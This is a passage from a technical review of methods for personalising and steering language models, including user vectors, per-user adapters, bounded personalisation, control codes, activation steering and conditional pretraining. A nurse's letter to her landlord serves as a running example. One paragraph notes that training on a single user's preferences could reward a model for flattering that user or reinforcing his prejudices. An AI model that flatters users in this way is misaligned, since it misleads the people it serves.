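4. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to make people's actual choices more probable. A penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard one, which discourages the encoder from packing in detail that doesn't help prediction.
5. The developer trains the model that writes the answers to earn a high reward for many different values of z, with z as one of its inputs.
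6. A new user makes a few choices, the encoder computes her vector, and the model uses it. No weights change.

In the length example, the encoder could learn to represent the two groups of users differently. The reward model would then score short answers highest for one group and long answers highest for the other, whereas a pooled reward model scores short answers slightly higher for both.

Comparisons show the order of a user's preferences but not their scale, so the learned rewards may be far larger for some vectors than for others. This complicates the fifth step by making it harder to train one model for everybody. Because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, Poddar and colleagues replace each raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer the answer to others in the data.

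In the main language test, two simulated users judged answers either by helpfulness or by honesty. An ordinary reward model based on Llama-2-7B predicted their choices 47% of the time, and a version with a user vector did so 76% of the time. The ordinary model's score was low by design because the team had removed the pairs on which the users agreed. With GPT-2, a much smaller model, the user vector gave 75% accuracy for two simulated users but only 61% for four, compared with 53% for the ordinary model. Real users differ in many more than four ways. These figures also measure only how well a reward model predicts choices. The paper tested the fifth and sixth steps on simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or putting a bowl where its owner wants it. A model that writes better letters for individual people would be stronger evidence.

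### An adapter for each user

The alternative is to store the user's preferences in weights. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) presents One PEFT Per User. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes adapters. The developer trains a private adapter on one user's history, such as texts she has written or tags she has given to films. When that user makes a request, the software attaches her adapter and can also add a profile and relevant items from her history to the prompt. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on all seven tasks of LaMP, a benchmark for personalised output.

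Comparisons can show preferences that a user's history may not. An adapter trained on the nurse's old letters would probably write another mild letter, as would a base model imitating her. Her comparisons can show that she prefers a firmer letter than she would write herself. A developer could train an adapter on comparisons, but each user would have to make enough of them.

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* also acknowledges that its tests cover one task per user and that an adapter learns from a user's whole history, even if the user's interests have changed or conflict. A user vector has the same weakness if it describes the person but not the occasion. The nurse may want to sound blunt with her landlord and gentle with a patient's family, and a single setting for "firmness" would get one of these wrong. The shared model has to infer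 from the prompt when each preference applies.

The table compares the two approaches. The storage figures are illustrative. They are calculated at two bytes per number, for a vector of 512 numbers and a rank-16 adapter on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of a model's 32 layers.

| | User vector | Adapter per user |
|---|---|---|
| Data from each new user | 2 to 8 comparisons in the main language tests | Her own history |
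| Data the developer needs first | Many comparisons, grouped by person | None beyond the shared model's training data |
| Work for each new user | One pass through the encoder | A training run |
| Storage per user | About 1 kilobyte | About 17 megabytes |
| Storage for a million users | About 1 gigabyte | About 17 terabytes |

Storage is a minor obstacle, since 17 terabytes fits on one large hard drive, but training is a bigger one. A developer with a million users would need a million training runs, and would probably have to repeat them whenever it replaced the shared model, because an adapter adjusts one particular set of weights. If the developer used vectors instead, it would retrain the shared system once and run everyone's saved choices through the new encoder.

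A later method, Per-Pcs, lets users share pieces of their adapters and build new adapters from other people's pieces, according to the survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024). This could help new users with little history. But it weakens the separation between users that makes private adapters attractive, since a piece trained on one person's letters would help write someone else's.

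The choice between the two depends on how unusual the user's taste is. A vector can only select among the differences the shared reward model learned from earlier users, so it suits someone whose taste resembles theirs. If none of those users wrote or liked letters in the aunt's style, there may be no vector for it. An adapter can learn something new if the user has enough examples of it.

### Personal choice within shared limits

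In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) criticise the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, working under a developer's guidelines, now shapes the answers that hundreds of millions receive. They expect personalised large language models to need fewer prompts, to suit people whose values or dialects the defaults neglect, and to give users a sense of ownership. But they also describe several ways in which a model could satisfy a user's preferences while harming that user or others.

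Training a model on one user's preferences could reinforce that user's prejudices. Suppose a user keeps choosing answers that blame immigrants for his problems. A reward model can't distinguish this from a taste for short sentences, because the data for both are choices between answers. Training would give him more such answers, and his choices among them would strengthen the pattern. A shared reward limits this loop because other people's judgements outweigh his. The same process could also reward a model for flattering its user.

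Personal objectives also require personal data. Poddar and colleagues' method needs no demographic details, but someone who always picks the religious reply to a message about grief has revealed something about her faith. Kirk and colleagues think profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers traits from behaviour than when users report them. But asking users to rate answers gives them unpaid work that benefits the company, and the people the defaults serve worst would have to do the most.

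A model that suits someone very well may also make them depend on it. Kirk and colleagues compare this risk with social media, where companies earn more the longer people stay. Much of their case rests on comparisons with older technologies, and they do not rank the risks by probability or severity. Their case gives good reasons for caution but little idea of how often the harms would occur.

They reply by proposing personal choice within limits at three levels, where no lower level can override a higher one. Law comes first and rules out content such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits on contested matters, such as whether users can have a model with far-left or far-right views or only a centrist one. Users decide the rest, including style, reading level and what the model remembers.

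To hold against a strong preference, such a limit has to work as a constraint on the personal objective:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in S(x)} r(x, y, u)$$

Here S(x) is the set of answers that the law and the company permit for prompt x, and the user's reward is used only to choose among them. Subtracting a penalty from the reward instead may not exclude forbidden answers. If the penalty is 5 points and a forbidden answer scores 6 points above the best permitted one on the user's objective, the forbidden answer still scores higher after the penalty.

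This is a good reply to the worry that harmful requests could be treated as personal taste, at least where people can agree on what belongs in S(x). It helps much less with prejudice, privacy and dependence. Many slanted but lawful answers could each pass the test and together leave someone with a distorted view of the world, and a limit on what the model writes does not restrict what the company stores. Those problems need other rules, such as limits on data collection or a way for users to see and reset what the system has inferred about them.

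Company-level rules also bring back some of the developer control that the third view set out to remove. The developer still decides which political views the model may reflect back to a user, and Kirk and colleagues accept that profit may influence the decision. This matters little for most writing tasks. The aunt's tone is a question of style, so the nurse could have it under almost any company's rules. But she could not count on getting a letter that threatens to publish the landlord's home address, however often she picks that version in comparisons.

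## Fourth view: control needs an input separate from the text

Suppose the nurse pastes her landlord's last three emails into the chat to supply details about the boiler, then asks for a firmer letter. The emails are chatty and apologetic, and the model processes them in the same sequence as her request. Its reply may become more like them in tone, although she only wanted it to use the facts. Supporters of the fourth view think this will keep happening as long as instructions and source material share one stream of text. They want the user's settings to reach the model through a separate input that pasted text can't change.

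The third view's user vector can be a separate input of this kind. Supporters of the third view want the vector because people differ, while supporters of the fourth want a separate input because one piece of text can override another.

Castillo and colleagues argue from the mixture account, in which the context determines how much weight each source gets. If the model receives the source f as a separate input, its prediction becomes p(x | c, f), and the context no longer sets the weights. In the earlier example, with the source fixed at "advice forum", the tenant would get a short, direct answer 20% of the time, whether or not she numbered her questions. The text would still have some influence, because the prediction also depends on c.

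Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the general aim as generating text x with probability p(x | C), where C is the properties someone wants, while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. This definition doesn't specify how C enters the network. C can be given as extra text, as numbers added to the internal states, or through a part of the network built for it.

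### Control codes and preference labels

The early methods put C into the text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, pretrained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and began every training passage with a control code, a token that named its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The loss is the usual one, except that every prediction also depends on the code c:

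$$L = -\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\,c)$$

A user then picks a code, and the model continues her text in that source's style. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the code "Relationships" produced a neighbour who was a jerk, and "Legal" produced one who was threatening to sue over a pool. Users can also combine codes, for example to get a review with a particular star rating. Keskar and colleagues point out that people can get a community's style this way without knowing how to imitate it in a prompt, so they don't have to invent the worksheets and writing guides that base models need.

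The main limitation is the limited list of codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counted around 50, with none for two of its seven test topics, the military and space. Developers can add codes later without pretraining the model again, as *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) did. But a code for a source brings in everything typical of that source, so a code for solicitors' letters would make the nurse's letter longer as well as firmer. The code is also just the first token in the same sequence as whatever the user pastes in.

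Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text by quality instead of source. In one experiment, they used a classifier to score every sentence of the training text for offensive content. They put a "good" marker before sentences that scored below a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then pretrained a model on all of it. When they generated text starting with the "good" marker, the output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model pretrained in the ordinary way. The training text still included the offensive sentences, so the model could learn from them, but it learned to give them high probability only after the "bad" marker.

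Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinarily pretrained models with the same labels, on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. These models still produced more offensive text than the one trained with labels from the start. Korbak and colleagues think unlearning a behaviour is harder than never acquiring it. Their models had only 124 million parameters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current ones. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), another method was better than labels at resisting prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and filtering out the bad examples gave better results than labels on a coding test.

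Two markers can represent a developer's general standard of good text, but they can't specify what a particular user means by "firm". To add another marker, a developer would have to pretrain the model again, which Castillo and colleagues consider a major problem with the approach. Current methods either add finer controls after pretraining or include many more controls during pretraining.

### Setting weights on several rewards

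He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, let the user say how much each of several rewards matters. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), uses a list of weights p that are never negative and add up to 1. A user might set 0.6 for firmness and 0.4 for brevity. During training, the developer tries many settings on the same model and maximises

$$c_1\sum_{k} p_k J_k \;-\; c_2\,\max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar R, p)-\phi\big)$$

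Here J_k is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective for reward k, R̄ is the list of average rewards for the model's answers, MSE is the average squared difference between those rewards and the weights, and φ is the mismatch the developer tolerates. The algorithm recalculates the balance between c₁ and c₂ during training.

The second term lets the weights adjust the output gradually. Suppose a letter can gain firmness only by losing brevity, so that the two rewards always add up to 1. A model trained only on the weighted sum would maximize either firmness or brevity. If the rewards also had to match the weights closely, the balance between the two would shift gradually as the weights changed.

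| Weight on firmness | Weight on brevity | Firmness and brevity, weighted sum only | Firmness and brevity, with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 and 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 and 0.0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

He and colleagues show the same contrast in a simple simulation, in which a fisherman can either fish or gather wood. When they trained a separate agent on each of nine weighted sums, one of the two activities dominated the results, whereas a single MOC agent divided its effort roughly according to the weights. On language tasks, they report that MOC followed the weights better than earlier methods and handled settings not used in training. One model serves every setting, while some alternatives need a separate model for each setting or each reward. With adapters, they could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics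 processor.

This is a clear improvement on a single pooled reward for anyone whose wishes match the available rewards. But the weights add up to 1, so the user who wanted a firmer letter to her landlord, without making it longer, would have to lower the weight on brevity to raise the weight on firmness. To avoid this, she would need a third reward, such as politeness, to take the weight from. The matching term also penalises rewards above the target, so a letter that scored 0.9 on both firmness and brevity would lose points under equal weights, and the developer has to scale the rewards carefully. Nobody has trained a reward for the aunt's tone, so the user could get that tone only if some mixture of the existing rewards happened to produce it.

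With MOC, the software writes the weights as labels and numbers at the start of the prompt, and the model reads them in the same sequence as the landlord's emails. This gives the user a more exact format for her wishes, but it does not give the model a separate channel for them.

### Adding a direction to the internal states

Activation steering does bypass the text. In symbols, the subtraction method for firmness is

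$$v = \bar h_{\text{firm}} - \bar h_{\text{mild}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

The two barred terms are the average internal states for firm and mild letters at one layer of the network, h̃ is the steered state, and α is the strength. If a state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for firm letters and (1, 2) for mild ones, v would be (2, −1). At a strength of 0.5, the software would add (1, −0.5) to a state of (1.5, 1.5), giving (2.5, 1.0). It repeats this addition at every token, so the push stays the same size however long the conversation gets.

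The strength of a steering vector is hard to choose. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of steering a model to use emojis in its answer to "What is machine learning?" If the vector is too weak, the model gives its usual definition. At the right strength, the model adds an emoji or two. If the vector is too strong, the model produces a row of emojis instead of an answer.

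Xu and colleagues' SteerEval benchmark provides the main evidence against relying on this method. It tests the same kind of trait at three levels of detail. For example, the model has to express personal autonomy at the broadest level, do so by presenting decisions as its own choice at the next, and use the word "self-authored" at the most specific. For the landlord letter, the levels might be a firm tone, firmness through a deadline, and the words "within 14 days". The benchmark has eight targets at each level in each of three areas (personality, sentiment and language features).

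The team combined the grades for the trait, for following the instruction and for fluency into a harmonic mean, which one bad grade pulls down sharply. An answer graded 4, 4 and 0.1 would get 0.29. Besides the difference of averages, they tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the states vary most, and RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas.

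| Target | No steering | Prompt with three examples | PCA | Difference of averages | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 1.19 | 3.02 | 1.78 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Manner of expression | 1.18 | 3.22 | 1.49 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact wording | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| All levels | 0.81 | 3.12 | 1.11 | 1.98 | 2.56 |

These are averages of the paper's detailed scores. The figures in its text for exact wording are slightly lower (0.05, 0.07 and 1.72), but they don't quite fit its overall scores. On either set of numbers, two of the three methods did no better on exact wording than the unmodified model. Raising the strength didn't solve this, because the trait score often stayed low even after the answers had begun to deteriorate.

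For a broad trait like firmness, then, steering can match a good prompt, but for specific wording, prompting is the better choice. This is a serious objection to steering as a general means of control, because users often want something specific. But the test leaves out the situation that motivates the fourth view, in which other text competes with the instruction. Xu and colleagues used single prompts with one target each, and no long conversations, so there was little competing text, which favors prompting.

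### Predicting when steering will work

Fan and colleagues partly answer this by attributing much of the unreliability to using the wrong steering strength. They steered three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, towards 150 traits on 50 prompts, and had another model judge 1.4 million answers. Averaged over all the strengths they tried, steering succeeded only 11 to 23% of the time, depending on the model and method. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between traits and somewhat between prompts.

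They found that the outcome can be predicted from the first few tokens. Their program lets the steered model write up to six tokens, compares its internal states with those of the unsteered model on the same tokens, and predicts whether the full answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. For vectors made from a difference of averages, its F1 score was about 0.8 on traits it had been trained on and about 0.7 on new ones. (An F1 of 1 means that a classifier finds every case of a category and raises no false alarms. These scores are averages over the three outcomes.) In most of its mistakes, it classified a successful answer as under-steered.

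The program can therefore rank the possible strengths before the model writes a full answer. Trying only the top 20 succeeded about 98% as often as an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. SteerEval tuned the strengths on separate validation questions, so choosing a strength for each prompt could well have raised its steering scores.

It probably would not have gotten the exact wording right. In Fan and colleagues' data, attempts to control surface features such as capital letters or emojis succeeded 7 to 15% of the time, compared with 13 to 30% for habits such as asking a clarifying question. The 98% is also a share of what the best strength could achieve, and for some requests no strength works.

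A cheaper test looks only at the examples used to make the vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared length of the vector by the spread of the states within the two groups:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+})+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

Each trace Tr(Σ) is the total variance within one group. The vector (2, −1) has a squared length of 5, so the ratio is 2.5 if each group has a variance of 1, and 0.25 if each has a variance of 10. Across six models and 38 sets of examples, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's choices. A developer could use this ratio to discard a poor set of letters before steering the model.

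A vector with a high ratio can still stand for the wrong trait. If all the firm letters in the examples are also long, the two groups will be far apart partly because of length, and the vector will push towards length as well as firmness. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the ratio tracked the true direction with a correlation of 0.91, but they used artificial data in which the other features were random noise. In real letters, firmness and length go together. The tests on real models were also multiple-choice, so they did not measure fluency.

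Steerability seems to depend on pretraining too. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered saved copies of one model from different stages of its training. A vector for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through, then its effect rose sharply. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust started to work later and gave weaker control. The model could already write angrily when prompted before the anger vector worked, so a model can be able to write in a tone without being steerable towards it. The paper links the change to how cleanly a straight boundary can separate the model's internal states for anger from the others. Ordinary pretraining has no objective for this separation, so a developer who wants a dependable control could try to train for it.

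### A control channel built in during pretraining

Castillo and colleagues do this with conditional pretraining. They extend the two markers used by Korbak and colleagues to hundreds of labels and move the labels out of the text. They trained their larger model, MANCELLE-3B, on documents prepared in four steps.

1. The team cut each document into passages of 128 tokens and ran every passage separately through Gemma-3-4B, an existing base model. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into features people can often interpret, recorded which of 65,536 features appeared in it.
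2. They dropped features that were too rare, too common or too unclear, merged those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that best covered the text. This left 844 control units, each with a description in words.
3. For each passage, they listed some units that were present as positive signals and some that were absent as negative ones, and left out the rest.
4. They spliced text from different documents together, so that earlier text would be a poorer guide to what came next and the model would have to rely on the signals.

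The network has an encoder, which reads the signals for a passage, and a decoder, which writes the text one token at a time. The decoder can look up the encoder's output at every step, but the text is never fed into the encoder. So if the nurse marks "apology" as absent, the landlord's three apologetic emails cannot change that signal.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j,\ell}\log p\big(y_{j,\ell}\mid \text{earlier text},\, f_{\le j}\big) \;+\; 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

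The first is the usual penalty for next-token prediction, where y_{j,ℓ} is token ℓ of passage j, N is the number of tokens, and f_{≤j} denotes the signals up to and including passage j. These include signals that describe the passage the decoder is about to predict. By design, they reveal part of the answer, and the model lowers its loss by learning to use them.

In ordinary use, the features of the next passage aren't known in advance, so the second loss, 𝓛_feat, trains the decoder to predict which units that passage will contain. If it gives "apology" an 80% chance, the loss for that unit is 0.22 when an apology follows and 1.61 when none does. The model then feeds its predictions to the encoder, and a user steers it by shifting them towards what she wants. Predictions she leaves alone still come from the text so far, so the input is separate from the text only for the features she sets.

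She does not have to search through 844 units. The software can compute the setting from examples by subtracting the average features of texts without a trait from those of texts with it. It can also convert a one-sentence description into a setting. Matching the sentence to the descriptions of the units worked badly, because the result had a similarity of only 0.03 to the setting computed from examples, where 1 would be a perfect match. A trained correction raised the similarity to 0.41 on new traits, which is still well short of a perfect match.

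### Results for the MANCELLE models

The tests paired each of 100 traits with 10 instructions. Another model judged how clearly each answer showed the trait, whether it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. Castillo and colleagues compared MANCELLE-3B with three models of similar size, including Pythia-2.8B, which they had fine-tuned themselves on the same ordinary conversations. In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge and HumanEval tests programming.

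| Model | Pretraining tokens | Steering compared with MANCELLE-3B | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | 500 billion | | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT | 300 billion | Weaker with prompts, adapters or vectors | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Over 10 trillion | Similar with prompts | 57.0% | 68.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Over 10 trillion | Similar with prompts | 57.6% | 67.7% |

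Matching the steering of models trained on over 20 times as much text is a good result, although those models gave better answers overall. The smaller MANCELLE-400M allows a cleaner comparison, because the team also trained an ordinary model of almost the same size with the same data and recipe. The version with the control channel could be steered far more strongly than the ordinary model, or to the same strength with more fluent output.

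The comparison that matters most for what fine-tuning can do went against MANCELLE-3B. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia further on the conversations they had written to teach MANCELLE-3B steering, with the wanted trait described in the prompt. This model expressed the traits more strongly than MANCELLE-3B did. They say the comparison favours the fine-tuned Pythia, but it still shows that an ordinary model can learn to follow such requests very well through its text input. A second version of Pythia, which received the control units as a list in its prompt, steered less strongly than MANCELLE-3B. So the units themselves do not explain the good results, and plain English may be the better format when the control has to be given as text.

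The separate channel's clearer advantage is that MANCELLE-3B generally kept a chosen trait better than the other models when text in the prompt worked against it. This fits the theory, but it also means that the case for the fourth view depends on how often a user's material conflicts with her instructions. A well-trained prompt may be enough for a nurse who pastes in nothing, while a company whose assistant reads customers' emails all day has more use for a control that still works when the text conflicts with it.

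The test may overstate how well the method works. The traits come from AxBench, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The control units come from the same kind of features, so they may suit these traits better than an ordinary request. The training signals also record only whether a feature appears anywhere in a passage, not how much of it there is, which makes them a crude basis for a request like "slightly firmer".

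Building in a channel also takes a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues had the resources to label only 54 billion tokens, so they repeated them nearly ten times. They attribute MANCELLE-3B's slightly lower scores than Pythia's to this repetition, and estimate that labelling enough text to avoid it would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. They mention two approaches that need less computation. One encodes instructions and data differently, and the other gives an already pretrained model a dedicated route to its system prompt. Their main comparisons include neither, so they don't show whether the channel has to be there from the start of pretraining.

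A separate input also carries only the information someone puts into it. The nurse could set it using her aunt's letters, without having to describe their tone as she would in a prompt made of adjectives. But the researchers used 144 examples per trait to create their settings, all written by a language model, and she may have only three letters.

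## Does fine-tuning widen or narrow what a user can get?

Supporters of the four views expect fine-tuning to affect a user's options differently. On the first view, fine-tuning picks one of the many writers in a pretrained model, so the model should still be able to produce the letter the nurse wants, but the letter becomes harder to get if the chosen writer wouldn't write it. On the second, fine-tuning widens her choice, because she can now ask for things she once had to build a careful document to get. Supporters of the third view expect training on pooled preferences to narrow a model's output towards majority taste, and training on individual goals to widen it. Supporters of the fourth expect even a well-trained model to keep changing things she didn't mention, as long as it receives her request as text.

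### What a model can write and what a user can reach

"What a user can get" depends both on the model's range and on her ability to steer it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two:

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Here r is how well a text suits one user. The best text anyone could write for her scores r\*_X, the best text the model can write scores r\*_S, and the text she gets scores r(h). If those scores are 10, 9 and 6 for the nurse's letter, she loses 1 point because of the model's limits and 3 because the model is hard to steer.

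Narrowing a model can make it look easier to control. A model that could write only one letter would have no steerability gap, because the user would always get the best letter it could write. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to fewer random seeds, users could reproduce a target image more closely, but the generator did worse at matching pictures from other models.

The study isolated steering by taking each goal from the model's own output, so that the model could certainly reach it. Each of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. A participant saw the original and the rewrite, and had five attempts to make the same model produce that rewrite. Across 118 headlines, other people said they would be very satisfied with the result only 17% of the time. The last attempt was closer to the target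 rewrite than the first about half the time, which is no better than chance.

The larger image study suggests why practice helped so little. Users' best attempts were closer to the target than their first ones, but a program that reworded the first prompt without seeing the target or the result produced 52% as much improvement. Much of the users' gain evidently came from having several tries.

The headline task was harder than ordinary use in that participants could not use words that appeared only in the target. But they could see exactly what the target was, which made the task easier than that of the woman who wants her aunt's tone. The study found that the assistants of 2024 still had a large steerability gap, but it included no base models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning had widened or narrowed that gap.

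### Measuring a miss

Chang and colleagues score each property of a text from 0 to 1, so that the original text, the user's goal and the model's output become three points, z₀, z\* and ẑ. The steering error, or distance from goal to output, has two parts:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert$$

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

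The symbol ∥ marks the part of the miss along the requested direction, and ⊥ marks the part at right angles to it. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the change the user asked for. Orthogonality is the amount of side effects as a share of the change the model made.

Suppose a user wants a letter to be harder to read and says nothing about formality. The letter starts at 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality. The goal is to raise reading difficulty to 0.7 and keep formality at 0.3, but the model returns a letter at 0.6 on both.

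| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | √(0.1² + 0.3²) | 0.316 |
| Miscalibration | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Orthogonality | 0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 0.3²) | 0.71 |

On the paper's scale, she asked to raise the letter from about a US sixth-grade reading level to a tenth-grade one and got a ninth-grade letter, which is three-quarters of the change she requested. But the letter's formality increased as much as its reading difficulty did. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so a score of 0.71 means that the two were 45 degrees apart.

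Side effects and miscalibration need to be considered together, because a model that returns the letter unchanged has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. SteerEval's grades would not directly show that the letter had become more formal.

### How far ordinary assistants miss

The main study used four properties of text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and summaries of TV episodes, and set 32 goals for each, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each request asked for changes to three of the four properties. Fixed formulas scored the results, so the scores did not depend on a grader's taste.

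Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking the level of each property at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, or about 46 degrees from the requested direction, so the letter in the example is fairly typical. Larger models were better at moving the right distance. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly depended on a model's size or age, and the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

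Models were less accurate when a request combined properties in an unusual way. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when a request moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal". The comparison included only fine-tuned assistants, so it can't show how much of the link between the two properties the models had already learned in pretraining.

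Better prompt wording did more to correct the size of the changes users asked for than to prevent side effects, which are changes they didn't ask for. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, suggesting specific edits and dropping the instruction to leave everything else alone cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Keeping that instruction reduced side effects in some versions of the prompt, but they stayed high. The instruction seems to make the model hold back on all changes, including the ones the user wants.

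The team then had the same model write several rewrites for each request, and a program chose the one closest to the goal. With four attempts, the median error was 0.404, lower than a single attempt from any model they tested, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. This supports the first view, because the small model could already produce the better rewrites, though only rarely. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so going from 4 attempts to 128 would lower it by at most 0.155 and require 32 times as much text. The program also knew the goal's exact coordinates, and a user without such a program would have to read all 128 letters to choose one.

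### Training on the distance itself

If good rewrites are rare, reinforcement learning can make them more common. Chang and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B with the steering error as a penalty, on 3,072 goals for 384 texts. To keep the problem simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was for a change in one of them. The table shows averages for 1,024 goals on new texts, and lower is better in every column.

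| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

One attempt from the trained model was much closer to the goal than the best of 128 from the untrained one. That is the clearest case so far of fine-tuning giving users something they could not practically get before. It did so by moving the text the right distance. Side effects did not improve, at 0.147 before training and 0.160 after it. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but in its table that is the figure for the best of 128.)

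The comparison slightly favors the model before training, because it returned the original text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, which left no side effects to count. After training, the model stopped copying and changed the text much more, so keeping the share of unwanted change roughly steady was a modest success. But because the edits were larger, users probably got more unwanted change in total.

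Chang and colleagues also tried requests to change both properties at once, which the model had not seen in training.

| Request | Orthogonality before | Orthogonality after |
|---|---|---|
| Both properties in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| The two in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.005 |

The gap shrank mainly because the easier requests got worse, by 0.106, while the harder ones improved by only 0.013. Someone who wanted a letter that was harder to read but less formal, for example, would have seen almost no reduction in side effects. This weakens the paper's interpretation that the model had learned to control the two properties independently.

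The last two rows of the first table show that whatever the training penalty left out got worse. Training the model only to avoid side effects nearly eliminated them, but its output was further from what was requested than the unchanged text. Training it only on distance more than doubled the side effects. This is a warning for real letters, which have many more properties than anyone has written a formula for. Chang and colleagues leave qualities such as style to later work.

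### Learning from examples after instruction tuning

A user who can't describe her goal can sometimes give examples of it. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model might use them. Examples can prompt the model to apply something it already knows, such as how to translate, or they can provide new information that should override its expectations, such as how a particular person writes emails. Using examples in the second way is called in-context steerability, and the letter-writer needs it when she pastes in her aunt's letters.

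The team compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built a collection of more than 90 tasks that require adapting to new information, such as predicting someone's next survey answer from earlier ones, and added eight tests of general capability for contrast. They tried three prompt formats on the tuned models and kept the best result. The table shows how often instruction tuning significantly changed accuracy.

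| Kind of task | Comparisons | Lower | No significant change | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to new information | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General capability | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(In each row, the paper's counts add up to one less than the total.) Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what preference training teaches.

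Instruction tuning therefore made the models worse at using examples that contradicted what they would otherwise predict, but not at using examples in general. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the tuned models' default predictions are too strong for a few examples to override, or that training on tasks with a single right answer caused the problem, but they have not tested either explanation.

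Some of the drops in accuracy were small, but calibration got much worse. This matters because an assistant that is sure it knows what a user wants has little reason to ask. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate grew from 1.5 to about 22 percentage points.

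### Training on many answers instead of one

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to assign 100% probability to one good answer. Sorensen and colleagues propose an alternative that starts from the pretrained model.

1. They write a description of a task or a person, followed by several outputs from that same source in random order. One training text might hold many survey answers by one respondent, or many poems of one type.
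2. They train the model to predict the outputs, and do not count the description or the questions in the loss.
3. In a fifth of the training texts, they leave out the description, so that the model has to work from the examples alone.
4. They go through about 38,800 such texts once.

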